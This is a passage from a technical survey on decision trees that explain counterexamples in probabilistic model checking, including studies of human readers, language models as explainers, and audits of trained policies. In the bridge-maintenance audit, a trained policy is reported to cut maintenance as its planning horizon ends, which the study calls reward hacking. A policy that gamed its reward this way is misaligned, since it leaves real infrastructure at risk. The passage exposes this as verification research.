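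Early stopping uses the training examples, but a split needed to reproduce them may hardly affect the probability of reaching a bad state. Pruning can remove such a split because it evaluates the resulting strategy. Every candidate requires a model-checking run, so the tool attempts pruning only on trees with fewer than 50 nodes. The search is also greedy and rejects any tree outside the tolerance, even if further pruning would lead to a smaller tree within it, so the result may not be the smallest possible.

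#### Leaves that name an unavailable action

A leaf may name an action that is unavailable in some of its states. In those states, the system chooses uniformly at random among the available actions, so the tree does not need to test which actions are available. A one-leaf tree labelled "send" means "send whenever possible, and otherwise do anything", and the random choices may contribute much of the probability. This is legitimate for a counterexample because random choices also form a strategy and Storm includes them in the calculation. But the reader has to know about the convention. Kinská and colleagues note that users can switch off the heuristics that rely on it.

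Kinská and colleagues illustrate the process with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a place that needs repair without hitting an obstacle. Each move has a 10% chance of sliding the robot south instead. An exact tree from dtControl 2 has 33 nodes. Dropping states that cannot matter reduces it to 21 nodes with no loss, and allowing ε = 0.001 reduces it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top border, right to the edge and then down. This route is slightly worse than optimal, because a robot that keeps going up may slide into an obstacle.

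The tool also accepts temporal logic requirements that need a strategy with memory. For these, it adds a variable for the memory state, which the tree can test. Storm numbers the memory states arbitrarily, so a test such as "memory state ≤ 2" means little to a reader. Kinská and colleagues call the readability of these trees "somewhat questionable". The counterexamples considered here avoid this problem because a strategy for reaching a bad state needs no memory.

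### Results on 38 benchmarks

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, 34 of them with roughly 40,000 to 500,000 states. They ran twelve configurations, combining the three lists of allowed actions with four ways of weighting states, and kept the smallest tree for each benchmark. With ε = 0.01, this tree had at most 15 nodes on 30 benchmarks, including 18 where it had a single node. On the other eight it could be far larger. For a protocol in which processes must reach consensus, the smallest trees had 23 to 435 nodes, depending on the property.

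Most of this simplification is possible with an ε far smaller than 0.01. With ε = 10⁻⁶, 28 trees had at most 15 nodes. With ε = 0, 15 trees were that small, but ten benchmarks gave no result. On these ten, the strategy that Storm had computed as optimal fell slightly short of the optimal value in a second run of Storm, and the tool stopped. Storm was using its sound algorithms, so the cause was presumably rounding. This is a good reason to confirm a counterexample's probability with an exact certificate when it exceeds the bound by only a tiny margin.

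The same ε is also stricter on some benchmarks than on others. Eleven of the 38 concern an expected time, cost or utility instead of a probability. An error of 0.01 is negligible if the expected cost is in the hundreds, but if the highest probability any strategy can achieve is 0.009, every strategy is within 0.01 of it. The eight ordinary zeroconf benchmarks concern the lowest or highest probability of an event, so a reader can conclude little from a one-node tree at ε = 0.01 without knowing that probability.

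Some trees have only one node because the choices don't affect whether the requirement is met. In a self-stabilising protocol with ten processes, a scheduler decides which process passes on its token, and the requirement is that only one token eventually remains. dtControl 2 produced a tree with 1,317 nodes for a strategy that achieves this. The new tool found that the protocol succeeds with probability 1 under every schedule, so it removed every state and produced a one-node tree. For a safety bound, a result like this would mean that the fault lies in the system's random behaviour rather than in anyone's decisions.

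Kinská and colleagues also switched off parts of the tool to see how much each contributed. Averages over the benchmarks were as follows, with the ranges covering the different lists of actions and values of ε:

| Change | Effect on tree size |
|---|---|
| Keep the states that the first three removal tests would drop | 2.1 to 3.4 times as large before pruning |
| No early stopping | 1.1 to 1.7 times as large before pruning |
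| Both of these | 3.7 to 5.6 times as large before pruning |
| Pruning, over all trees | 16% to 58% smaller |
| Pruning, where it applied | 50% to 79% smaller |

Individual cases differ widely from the averages. In one case, the tree was 725 times as large without the removal tests. In others it was smaller without them, because the learner chooses each split greedily and sometimes builds a larger tree from less data.

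The best trees were smaller than those of dtControl 2 on every benchmark, and more than 100 times smaller on twelve of them. This partly compares two different tasks, since dtControl 2 has to reproduce the strategy exactly. The new tool solved all but one benchmark within 20 minutes on a single processor core, and its running time was not clearly related to model size.

Kinská and colleagues wrote their own version of the 2015 heuristic, whose trees sometimes missed the permitted ε. It differs from the original in two ways. It counts visits in all simulated runs, not only those that reach the target, because the interface to Storm does not show which runs reach it. It also uses the new tool's pruning. The original procedure checks each tree's probability, so a poor sample would have slowed it down but not made it accept a false counterexample.

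### The best tree of a given depth

dtControl2+ε first decides which actions are allowed and then looks for a tree that fits them. One can also fix the depth of the tree, meaning the number of tests on its longest path, and search for the best strategy that any tree of this depth can express. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, show the difference with a maze in which each move has a 10% chance of ending in a neighbouring cell that the robot did not aim for. The optimal strategy leaves the maze in 12.8 steps on average, and a tree needs depth 4 to express it. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It keeps the robot away from a staircase-shaped corner and accepts bad decisions inside that corner. A method that only compresses the optimal strategy has no reason to avoid the corner.

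Such a search can also prove that no small counterexample exists. If the best tree of depth k does not exceed the bound, every counterexample tree with the same kind of tests must be deeper. For the robot, the best tree of depth 0 is "always fast", with a value of 0.20, so a counterexample to the bound of 0.205 needs at least one test.

#### Why the search is hard

Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, as is finding a smallest witnessing subsystem. They start from the known hard problem of deciding whether, given a set and a list of triples of its elements, one can choose triples that cover every element exactly once.

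For nine elements, the proof builds a chain of twelve states, one for each element and three extra. In each state, exactly one action leads to the next state, and all others lead to a dead end. This action is different in every state, so a tree must send all twelve states to different leaves to reach the end of the chain. Each test in the tree can check whether the current state belongs to a given triple, or whether it is one particular state. The tree may have depth 5.

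On the branch where every answer is "no", each test for a triple removes at most three states. If three triples cover all nine elements without overlapping, only the three extra states remain, and the last two tests can separate them. If the triples overlap, at least four states remain, and two tests that each pick out a single state cannot separate them. So a tree of depth 5 exists only if the puzzle has a solution, and an efficient way to find the best tree would also solve the puzzle.

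#### OMDT: one integer program

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, write the whole search as a single mixed-integer linear program, called OMDT. It has these variables:

- For each inner node of the tree, a 0-or-1 variable for every possible test. Exactly one of them is 1.
- For each state s and inner node m, a direction d(s, m), which is 0 if the state goes left at that node and 1 if it goes right.
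- For each leaf t, a 0-or-1 variable c(t, a) for every action. Exactly one of them is 1.
- For each state and action, a variable π(s, a), which is 1 if the tree takes action a in state s.
- For each state and action, a number x(s, a) ≥ 0 for how often a run takes a in s, with later visits counting for less.

The numbers x(s, a) play the same role as the expected visits in a Farkas certificate and must balance in the same way, so that the visits to a state match the arrivals there. The solver maximises the total reward, the sum of x(s, a) times the average reward for taking a in s.

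Further constraints connect the tree to the strategy. In a tree with a single test, the constraint for the right leaf is d(s, m) + c(t, a) − 1 ≤ π(s, a). Position 2 of the robot goes right at the test x ≤ 1, so d is 1, and the right leaf names slow, so c is 1 for that action. The left side is then 1, which forces π to be 1 for slow at position 2. Finally, x(s, a) ≤ M · π(s, a) sets the visits to 0 for every action that the tree does not take. The constant M is 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, because all discounted visits together cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …

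The discount makes OMDT less suited to counterexamples. If a crash earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the robot's worst strategy scores 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.208 instead of 0.21. The discounted score never exceeds the true probability, so a score above the bound proves a violation, but a score below it doesn't rule one out. With a bound of 0.209, the program would miss the violation.

Vos and Verwer tested trees of depth 3, which have up to seven tests, in 13 environments. In eight of them, the best tree found performed nearly as well as the optimal strategy of any size. On a three-dimensional navigation task, it matched the optimum with seven tests, while dtControl's exact tree had 68. The tree did much worse on a frozen lake with 144 cells, where it reached the goal in 66% of runs, compared with 92% for the optimal strategy.

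The solver proved its tree to be the best of depth 3 within two hours in seven of the 13 environments. These proofs took between two seconds, for a lake of 16 cells, and about 42 minutes, for a stock-keeping problem with 101 states and 100 actions. The number of constraints grows with the number of states times actions times leaves, and each extra level of the tree doubles the number of leaves. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent has only 2,424 states, but its integer program has 218,175 constraints, and the solver did not even find a good tree in two hours. *SPOT* (2025) extends the integer-programming approach with a branch-and-bound search and reports shorter running times.

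#### dtPAYNT: discarding many trees at once

Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid the single large program in their tool dtPAYNT. It works on families of trees that have the same shape but differ in their tests and leaf actions. For each family, it builds an MDP that allows an action in a state if at least one tree in the family would take it there. Ordinary model checking then finds the best strategy σ for this MDP. Every tree in the family is one of the strategies allowed there, so none can do better than σ. There are three possible outcomes:

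- σ is no better than the best tree found so far. The tool discards the whole family.
- Some tree in the family expresses σ. That tree is the best of its family, so the tool records it and discards the rest.
- σ is better, but no tree in the family expresses it. The tool splits the family in two and examines each part.

To check whether a tree expresses σ, dtPAYNT uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The unknowns are the variable and the constant in each test and the action in each leaf. The conditions require every state that σ can reach to end up in a leaf with the action that σ takes in that state.

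If there is no solution, the solver returns a small set of conditions that conflict, often involving only two states. dtPAYNT then looks for two trees that differ in one entry such that, for each of these states, at least one of the trees agrees with σ. It splits the family on that entry.

For trees of depth 0, the robot's family has three members, because dtPAYNT also allows a leaf that says "choose at random". The search runs like this:

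1. The best strategy in the MDP for the whole family is fast, fast, slow, at 0.21. No single leaf expresses it, since position 1 needs fast and position 2 needs slow.
2. "Always fast" and "always slow" differ only in the leaf's action and cover both positions between them. They score 0.20 and 0, so the tool records "always fast".
3. It splits the family into "fast" on one side and "slow" or "random" on the other.
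4. The "fast" side cannot beat 0.20. On the other side, even a strategy that combines slow and random freely reaches only 0.063. The tool discards both and has proved that "always fast" is the best tree of depth 0.

At depth 1, the solver finds a tree for fast, fast, slow at once, and the search ends with 0.21. dtPAYNT searches from shallow to deep because a good shallow tree helps it discard families of deeper ones. It also looks first at trees that repeat the upper levels of the best shallower tree.

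Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPAYNT with OMDT on 21 models at depths 1 to 8, giving each run 20 minutes. The two tools did about equally well on the ten smaller models, with OMDT slightly ahead on two. OMDT was not ahead at any depth on the eleven larger models. Both tools ran out of time in most cases, so their trees were usually the best found but not proven optimal.

The quality score is 0 for a strategy that always chooses at random and 1 for the optimum. On a consensus protocol, dtPAYNT found a tree with ten tests and a score above 0.93, while dtControl's exact tree was 38 times as large. You can't tell from this score alone whether a tree is a counterexample. If the robot always chooses at random, it crashes with probability 0.0615, so "always fast", which crashes with probability 0.20, scores (0.20 − 0.0615) / (0.21 − 0.0615) = 0.93. Its crash probability violates a bound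 of 0.15 but not one of 0.205.

dtPAYNT can handle large models if a small tree is good enough. On a token protocol with a million states, it found an optimal tree with no tests, while dtControl's tree had 393,000. If good trees have to be deep, dtPAYNT fails to find them in time. Its best tree for one maze scored 0.76, and its six-test tree for a model of Pac-Man with 853,000 states also scored only 0.76.

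Experiments on a mutual exclusion protocol with about 308,000 states show that the size of dtControl's tree depends heavily on how the data is prepared. Kinská and colleagues report 171,373 nodes for dtControl 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues first removed unreachable states and states with only one action, after which dtControl needed 1,258 tests, or 2,517 nodes including the leaves. Both new tools reduce the tree to a single node, but removing those states accounts for most of the drop from 171,373 and requires no new algorithm.

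### Shrinking a large tree piece by piece

When a model needs a large tree, dtPAYNT can still shrink one that dtControl has built. It picks a subtree, keeps the rest of the tree fixed, and searches for a smaller replacement. Only the choice of actions in states that reach the subtree can change, so this is much easier than searching for a whole tree. dtPAYNT then moves on to the next subtree, as long as the total loss stays within 1%.

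Andriushchenko and colleagues tried this on two models for which dtPAYNT alone had found no good small tree. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, the method replaced 24 of the 34 subtrees it examined and cut the tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour. On a consensus protocol, it replaced 37 of 54 subtrees in an hour but only reduced the tree from 841 tests to 452. Both final trees scored 0.99. The tree with 22 tests has 45 nodes by Kinská and colleagues' way of counting.

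*Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a separate tool, dtNESt. It starts from a dtControl tree, shrinks subtrees with dtPAYNT, and feeds the result back to both tools for another round. It can handle much larger models than a search for the optimal tree can, but because the search is local, it may not find the smallest tree.

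In the tests by Kinská and colleagues, dtNESt was the strongest competitor, but the trees from dtControl2+ε were at most half as large on 23 of the 38 benchmarks and at most a tenth as large on ten. dtPAYNT solved only 15 of the 38, and nine of its trees were larger than those from dtControl2+ε. Kinská and colleagues expected dtPAYNT to produce the smallest possible trees, so they suspect an internal time-out or a bug. But dtPAYNT minimises depth, and a shallow tree can have more nodes than a deeper one.

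The developers of dtControl2+ε ran this comparison, just as the developers of dtPAYNT ran the one against OMDT. Jan Křetínský is an author of both dtControl2+ε and dtNESt, though, so the two are not strictly rivals. dtNESt was also set to aim for exactly optimal trees even where dtControl2+ε was allowed an error, because with a positive ε dtNESt mostly crashed and sometimes returned larger trees. Kinská and colleagues suggest using dtNESt to shrink the trees that dtControl2+ε produces, but the current prototype of dtNESt cannot take them as input.

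## What the trees have explained, and how well people read them

A tree with seven nodes is small enough to read, but someone still has to work out from it why the system fails. Brázdil and colleagues did this for zeroconf and mer, two protocols with real errors. Kinská and colleagues published interpretations of the trees for three other models, in which the strategy pursues a desirable goal. In all five cases, the people who interpreted the trees had also built the tool.

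### Zeroconf: a conflict noticed too late

In zeroconf, where devices choose their own network addresses, the error is an address conflict that nobody resolves. In the tree, a "good" action is one that helps to bring this error about. The seven nodes amount to three rules:

- Receiving a reply to a broadcast message is always bad.
- Detecting an address conflict is good if the clock variable z is above 0, and bad otherwise.
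- Every other action is good.

A strategy meant to prolong the conflict avoids a reply, because a reply would resolve it. Detection helps this strategy only after some time has passed. Brázdil and colleagues conclude that a conflict can persist if the protocol detects it too late.

The tree does not contain the word "late", so a reader has to know that z is a clock and recognise which command stands for detection. The tree also does not show how rare the error is.

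### Mer: a fault that precedes the visible error

In mer, two users share two resources, and the protocol should prevent simultaneous access to both. The upper part of the tree sets up overlapping requests, which the protocol is supposed to handle. User 1 must not request resource 2, so it can only request resource 1. User 2 requests resource 2 and then moves to its next internal state.

The lower part of the tree points to a command named `u1_request_comm`. Brázdil and colleagues looked it up in the model's source code and found that in this situation the scheduler wrongly grants user 1 access with some probability p. Otherwise the scheduler reacts correctly, and the remaining nodes of the tree then reset the situation.

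The error appears only when user 1 takes a further action after the faulty command and uses the resource. A programmer who looked only at the last step of a failed run would miss the fault. The tree includes the faulty command because the bad runs have to pass through it. The tree narrowed the search, but somebody who understood the code still had to find the fault.

### CSMA: who goes first

CSMA is a protocol for stations that share a cable. A station sends its message if the cable is free, and otherwise waits for a random time. Kinská and colleagues computed a strategy that minimises the expected time until two stations have delivered their messages. dtControl 2 needed 125 nodes to represent such a strategy, while the new tool needed five at ε = 10⁻⁶:

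| Station 1 | Cable | Action |
|---|---|---|
| starting or sending | no collision | let station 1 finish |
| starting or sending | collision | detect the collision |
| waiting or done | either | let station 2 finish |

Station 1 has priority. At ε = 0.01, the tree loses its row for collisions and has three nodes left. The action it gives is then presumably unavailable during a collision, and a random choice among the available actions works almost as well as the right one.

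Although this strategy doesn't violate anything, it shows that a very small tree can convey a lot when it tests variables the reader understands.

### What a one-node tree means

A one-node tree can mean that no choice matters, as in the self-stabilising protocol from the previous section, where agency is zero in all 1,023 states. If a violated bound produced such a tree, an engineer would have no decision to correct and would have to change the probabilities instead.

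This explanation fits only some one-node trees. Kinská and colleagues obtained such trees for 18 benchmarks at ε = 0.01, but only four benchmarks have zero agency in every state. A one-node tree may also mean that one simple rule is good enough, or that ε is larger than the value itself. The robot's "always go fast" is one such rule, and its crashes result from the choice of action, since going slow at x = 1 prevents every crash.

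The largest reduction, from 171,373 nodes to one, also needs a careful reading. It comes from the Pnueli–Zuck protocol, in which five processes compete for a shared resource. The strategy has to bring process 1 to a certain stage on its way to the resource. The tree's only leaf names the action that moves process 1 from stage 1 to stage 2. If the system chooses at random wherever this action is unavailable, process 1 reaches the required stage with probability 1.

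Kinská and colleagues explain that the value is 1 in every reachable state, which makes all choices optimal. But a strategy can make only optimal choices and still never reach its target, as in their own example of a system that moves back and forth between two states. In their data, only 4,096 of the protocol's 307,523 states have zero agency. In all the others, a scheduler designed to stop process 1 would have some chance of succeeding. The choices therefore matter here, although very little guidance is enough to make good ones.

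For firewire, Brázdil and colleagues obtained a tree with a single node, labelled "good", which allows every action. They concluded that the network always reaches its target, however its components behave. That may be true, but the tree does not prove it, because the label stands for choosing at random among all actions. A random choice can be certain to reach the target where a deliberate strategy would fail.

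One can compute both the lowest and the highest probability of reaching the bad states. If even the lowest exceeds the bound, no strategy can meet the requirement, and the system itself has to change. If only the highest does, whether the requirement is met depends on which choices are made.

### What can mislead a reader

The random fallback can hide the action that causes the errors. Suppose the robot's fast action at x = 1 were called "sprint". The tree "always fast" would then name an unavailable action at x = 1, so the robot would choose between sprinting and going slow with equal probability. It would crash with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. This would be a valid counterexample to a bound of 0.05, yet every crash would come from sprinting, which the tree does not mention. Tools would help readers by reporting how much of the error probability comes from paths through states where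 the fallback applies.

Node counts can also make a tree look simpler than it is. One of the three tests in the zeroconf tree checks whether the action is a particular PRISM command, which has three conditions and four updates. Readers need to understand this command to use the tree. Kinská and colleagues describe trees with at most 15 nodes as of "explainable size", but they did not test this limit on readers.

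Another risk is that readers take one tree for the only explanation. The CSMA tree gives priority to station 1, but if the two stations are alike, a tree that favours station 2 would work equally well. When the tree is a counterexample, this mistake can lead to a repair that doesn't work. Suppose again that both of the robot's actions at x = 2 crashed with probability 0.2. The learner would produce "always fast", and an engineer might forbid fast at x = 2, which would achieve nothing. Brázdil and colleagues suggest that a series of simple counterexamples can be useful for debugging. An engineer could repair one fault, run the model checker again and see whether another violating strategy remains.

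Finally, the violating strategy may be one that no real environment would follow. A strategy can depend on every variable in the model, including ones that no real user could see, and can time actions perfectly. In mer, it determines which resource each user requests and when every component acts. Real users have no reason to coordinate like this, so the error may be much rarer in practice than the model's maximum suggests. The strategy still shows that the model violates the requirement as written. But if the environment cannot behave like this at all, the engineer should correct the model rather than the protocol.

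### Studies with human readers

Neither Brázdil and colleagues nor Kinská and colleagues tested whether other people could use a tree to find a fault. The closest studies with human participants used trees that describe a controller's normal behavior rather than a violating strategy.

The largest study is by Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. They recruited 231 people online and showed them four short clips of a simulated car on a highway. For each clip, participants predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. They then repeated the task with one of four kinds of explanation of the car's policy: a decision tree, a prose description, a simplified and indented version of such a description, or a program made of if-else statements. The trees came from a collection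 with a limit of 15 nodes per tree.

When participants could look at an explanation, they answered more of the four questions correctly with the tree, by an estimated margin of about 1.3 questions over the simplified text and 1.1 over the ordinary prose. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, and those with little computer science experience also predicted better with the simplified text. The results therefore support using trees for engineers more than for the general public.

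Tambwekar and colleagues also varied an introductory video. The same policy drove the car in both versions, but some participants saw it crash at the end and others saw it reach the finish line. Those who saw it succeed had a better attitude towards the explained system, but their predictions were no better. This is a reason for auditors not to judge a policy by one memorable run.

Predicting an action is also easier than understanding why a system fails. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 participants to work out which action a tree takes in four situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They recorded accuracy and response times, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The tree imitates a trained neural network, and it tests 16 unnamed features, which are numbers the network extracts from the screen. On one path, the tree takes action 7 if feature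 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Participants can follow this path by comparing numbers, but it doesn't explain why Ms. Pac-Man should make that move. Qian and colleagues leave giving the features a meaning to future work.

Other studies are smaller. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 participants a similar prediction task, using a tree, a list of rules and a small neural network for balancing a pole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collected 19 opinions from AI experts on which of four policy formats was the most interpretable. The instructions told respondents they did not have to read the policies carefully, so the answers reflect first impressions more than comprehension.

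Researchers have known about this gap for years. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observed that earlier work had claimed, without testing this on people, that tree policies were easier to interpret. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) still measured interpretability by proxies such as the number of leaves, and called for controlled user studies.

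A direct test of counterexamples would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant a fault in a model and give some engineers the tree and others a list of paths or a witnessing subsystem. They could measure how many engineers in each group find the faulty command and how long it takes them.

### Language models as explainers

Many readers prefer text, so one could ask a language model to describe a tree in words, as Qian and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The text may be fluent but wrong, and Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, measured how accurately language models state the facts that such explanations depend on.

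Gross and Spieker used seven MDPs, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle, a scheduling task and the control of a dam. For each one, Storm computed the exact probability of reaching the goal from every state, and the effect of every action assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. The language model received a description of the environment and a question about one or more states. It might have to estimate the probability of success, name the best or worst action, or decide which of two states was safer. A program then compared the answer with Storm's result. Each environment had up to ten kinds of question, with up to 20 test cases of each kind. Gross and Spieker chose cases they expected to be hard, such as two states with almost equal values.

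| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

On randomly selected cases, the smallest model scored 0.55, about the same as guessing (0.54). Across all models and both ways of selecting cases, the hardest tasks were detecting that a set of states contains a dead end and naming the worst action. Explaining a counterexample would require both.

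Scores varied widely between environments. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing and 0.98 on a water-measuring puzzle, but only 0.59 on the scheduling task. It named the best action in a quarter of the hard scheduling cases, slightly less often than random guessing did. The two puzzles have well-known solutions, so the model may have remembered the answers instead of working them out.

These scores do not measure how well a language model would explain a violating strategy, because the questions concern the best behaviour in an environment, not a particular policy or tree. Gross and Spieker describe correct answers as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They measure danger as the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state, which is the risk that no strategy can avoid. For the robot this is 0 at every position, so a test for counterexamples would have to ask about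 the highest probability instead, which Storm can also compute. The experiment also covered only three open-weight models, with one answer per question, so it gives little indication of how the strongest proprietary models would do.

Gross and Spieker suggest that their scores indicate how far to trust the same language models where no formal model of the environment exists. Seven small environments are a narrow basis for this, especially since the scores vary so much among them. Where a formal model does exist, an auditor can use Storm to check individual claims in an explanation instead of relying on an average score. If a language model's explanation includes the claim that going slow at x = 1 would prevent the robot from ever crashing, one run of the model checker can confirm it.

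## Checking a trained policy inside a finite model

Given a finite model of the environment, an auditor can check whether a trained network violates a bound without understanding how the network works. The auditor builds the Markov chain that the network induces and runs the model checker on it. The result applies to the network itself rather than to a surrogate tree that imitates it.

### Querying the network in every reachable state

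COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, builds the induced chain like this:

1. Begin at the initial state.
2. Feed the state's variables to the network and read off the action it picks.
3. Look up in the MDP where this action can lead, and add those transitions to the chain with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until none is left. Stop at states where the outcome is already settled, such as a crash.
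5. Let Storm compute the probability of reaching a bad state in the chain.

For the robot policy "slow, fast, fast", this takes three queries and gives 0.04. A policy that goes slow at position 1 never reaches position 2, so two queries are enough and the network's decision at position 2 is irrelevant.

Many methods for verifying neural networks analyse the weights, so they depend on the network's architecture and size. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) point out in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* that querying the policy state by state avoids this dependence. A bigger network only makes each query slower. But this approach only works if the policy chooses from a finite list of actions based on the current state alone, and if the states it can reach are few enough to list.

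### Ordering blood platelets

In the platelet study from the first section, Gross modelled a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. A state records the day of the week, the stock in each of five age groups, the pending order and whether the next step is an order or a day's demand. On weekdays the policy orders between 0 and 30 units. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states and about 20.4 million transitions. The Markov chain used to check for running out of platelets has only 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, because the trained policy never reaches the other states.

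The policy has a 2.9% chance of running out within 200 steps, or about 100 days, since the model takes two steps per day. Storm also computed the lowest chance any strategy can achieve, about 0.0000000003. The chance of completely filling the store is 1.05% under the policy, and the minimum is 0. The two minima may require different strategies, since a blood bank that never orders will never fill its store. Even so, training left the policy far more likely to run out than necessary. An auditor with only the induced chain could not have known this, because computing the minimum requires the full MDP.

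Temporal logic allows more detailed questions. Gross asked how likely the stock is to stay at 5 units or more until it drops straight to 0. The probability was 1.5%, about half of the total 2.9%. A manager who watches for low stock would therefore get a warning in only about half of these cases.

Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6 and checked the policy again. The change affected 11.8% of the reachable states, but the chance of running out fell only from 2.9% to 2.87%. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when stock is plentiful. Another possible explanation is that the blood bank rarely visits those states, since the 11.8% counts each state once regardless of how often it is visited. One could distinguish the two explanations with the importance measure from the earlier sections.

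In another test, Gross removed individual inputs from the network. Removing the input for the amount of the freshest stock raised the chance of running out by 1,048%, to about 33%. This is surprising, because a policy that sees no fresh stock should order more, but COOL-MC may partly explain it. If a network picks an unavailable action, the tool substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. An order too large for the store is unavailable, so it would be replaced by the first action on the list, which is to order nothing. The result shows that the policy depends on this input, but not that it uses the input sensibly.

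### Maintaining three bridges

Gross used the same approach for a policy that maintains three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year the policy chooses between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement for each bridge, and it has a budget of 10 units per four-year cycle. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The chains are smaller, and their size depends on the question:

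| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 |
| A bridge reaches condition 2 or worse | 0.1191 | 13,766 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 |
| The budget reaches zero | 0.000001 | 27,033 |

The minimum is 0 in all four cases. Most of the deterioration rates are invented, so the percentages do not apply to real bridges. The study is more useful for the patterns it found in the policy's behavior.

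The clearest of these is about the end of the planning period. Gross always gave the network a year from the last four-year cycle, whatever the true date. The probability of a failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. The policy evidently maintains the bridges less when the end is near, because a failure after year 20 does not reduce its reward. Gross calls this reward hacking. A real bridge has to stand after year 20, so the fault lies in the reward and the time limit, and more training under the same reward would not remove it.

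The policy also reacts more strongly to the condition of bridge 1 than to that of the other two. Gross measured how much the network's output changes with each input. When bridge 3 was in bad condition and the other two were in good condition, bridge 3's rating was only the sixth most influential of seven inputs. This may be a weakness, but the three bridges are not identical, so the best policy need not respond equally to all three. One would have to retrain or alter the policy to find out how many failures the imbalance causes.

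The policy's most frequent choice costs 4 units, which is more than the budget can cover every year. If the network selects an action that exceeds the budget, the model carries out the first available action instead, which is to do no maintenance on any of the three bridges. Gross reports that the policy never chooses this action. If that count refers to the network's selections, the bridges may still go without maintenance in some years. An audit should state whether it counts the actions the network selects or those the model carries out, because Storm's probabilities are for the network and the substitution rule together.

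### Language models as policies

A language model can also act as a policy if a program describes each state in words and translates the reply into an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb added support for such policies to COOL-MC in their 2025 paper. For every reachable state, the program sends a prompt with the rules, the current state and a request for the name of an action. If it cannot find a valid action in the reply, it uses a default action. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

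The experiments compared five small open models with policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for each of three tasks: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and trading shares without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of the bad event in each task.

| Policy | Taxi out of fuel | Fall into the water | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
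| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because its agent never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which is exactly what results from always going up. The agent then slides back and forth along the top edge, where there are no holes. The trained policy falls in with probability 0.18, but the best possible chance of reaching the goal is 0.822, so any policy that crosses as often as possible carries about this much risk. A bound on the probability of a bad event is therefore of little use in judging a policy unless the auditor also checks that the policy does its job.

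These results apply to one combination of model, prompt, reply parser and seed. In normal use, a language model samples its words at random, and its output often depends on earlier steps. A Markov chain could include the random choices if the action probabilities were known, but the software that Gross and colleagues used did not provide them. The dependence on earlier steps is a bigger obstacle, because each different history would be a separate state.

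The models in that test were also tiny by current standards. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the PRISM code of an environment and had each write all the weights of a small neural network policy, without any training. COOL-MC then checked the network. On the frozen lake, a taxi task and the share-trading task, all 18 networks achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt. The language models may have seen these public benchmarks before, but the model checker's result for each network does not depend on where the weights came from.

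In a harder task, the taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, yet met the requirement with probability 1, because the taxi never reached the states where the network was wrong. Gross then had the language model correct the wrong decisions. This raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One of the remaining mistakes must have been in a state the taxi reached. The language model repaired the network after one round of feedback from the model checker.

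An audit can also stop too early. Gross took six networks that always completed two taxi jobs and checked them on a version with three jobs. Four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check had ended at the second job, so it had never queried the networks in later states.

### When choices remain open

In all of these studies, the policy makes every choice, so there is no other strategy to look for. In other systems, an opponent may also move, a sensor may report wrong values, or the modeller may not know how part of the environment behaves. Fixing the policy's actions then leaves a smaller MDP, whose remaining actions are those of the opponent, the sensor or the environment. The model checker can search this MDP for a violating strategy, and a tree can describe the conditions under which the policy fails.

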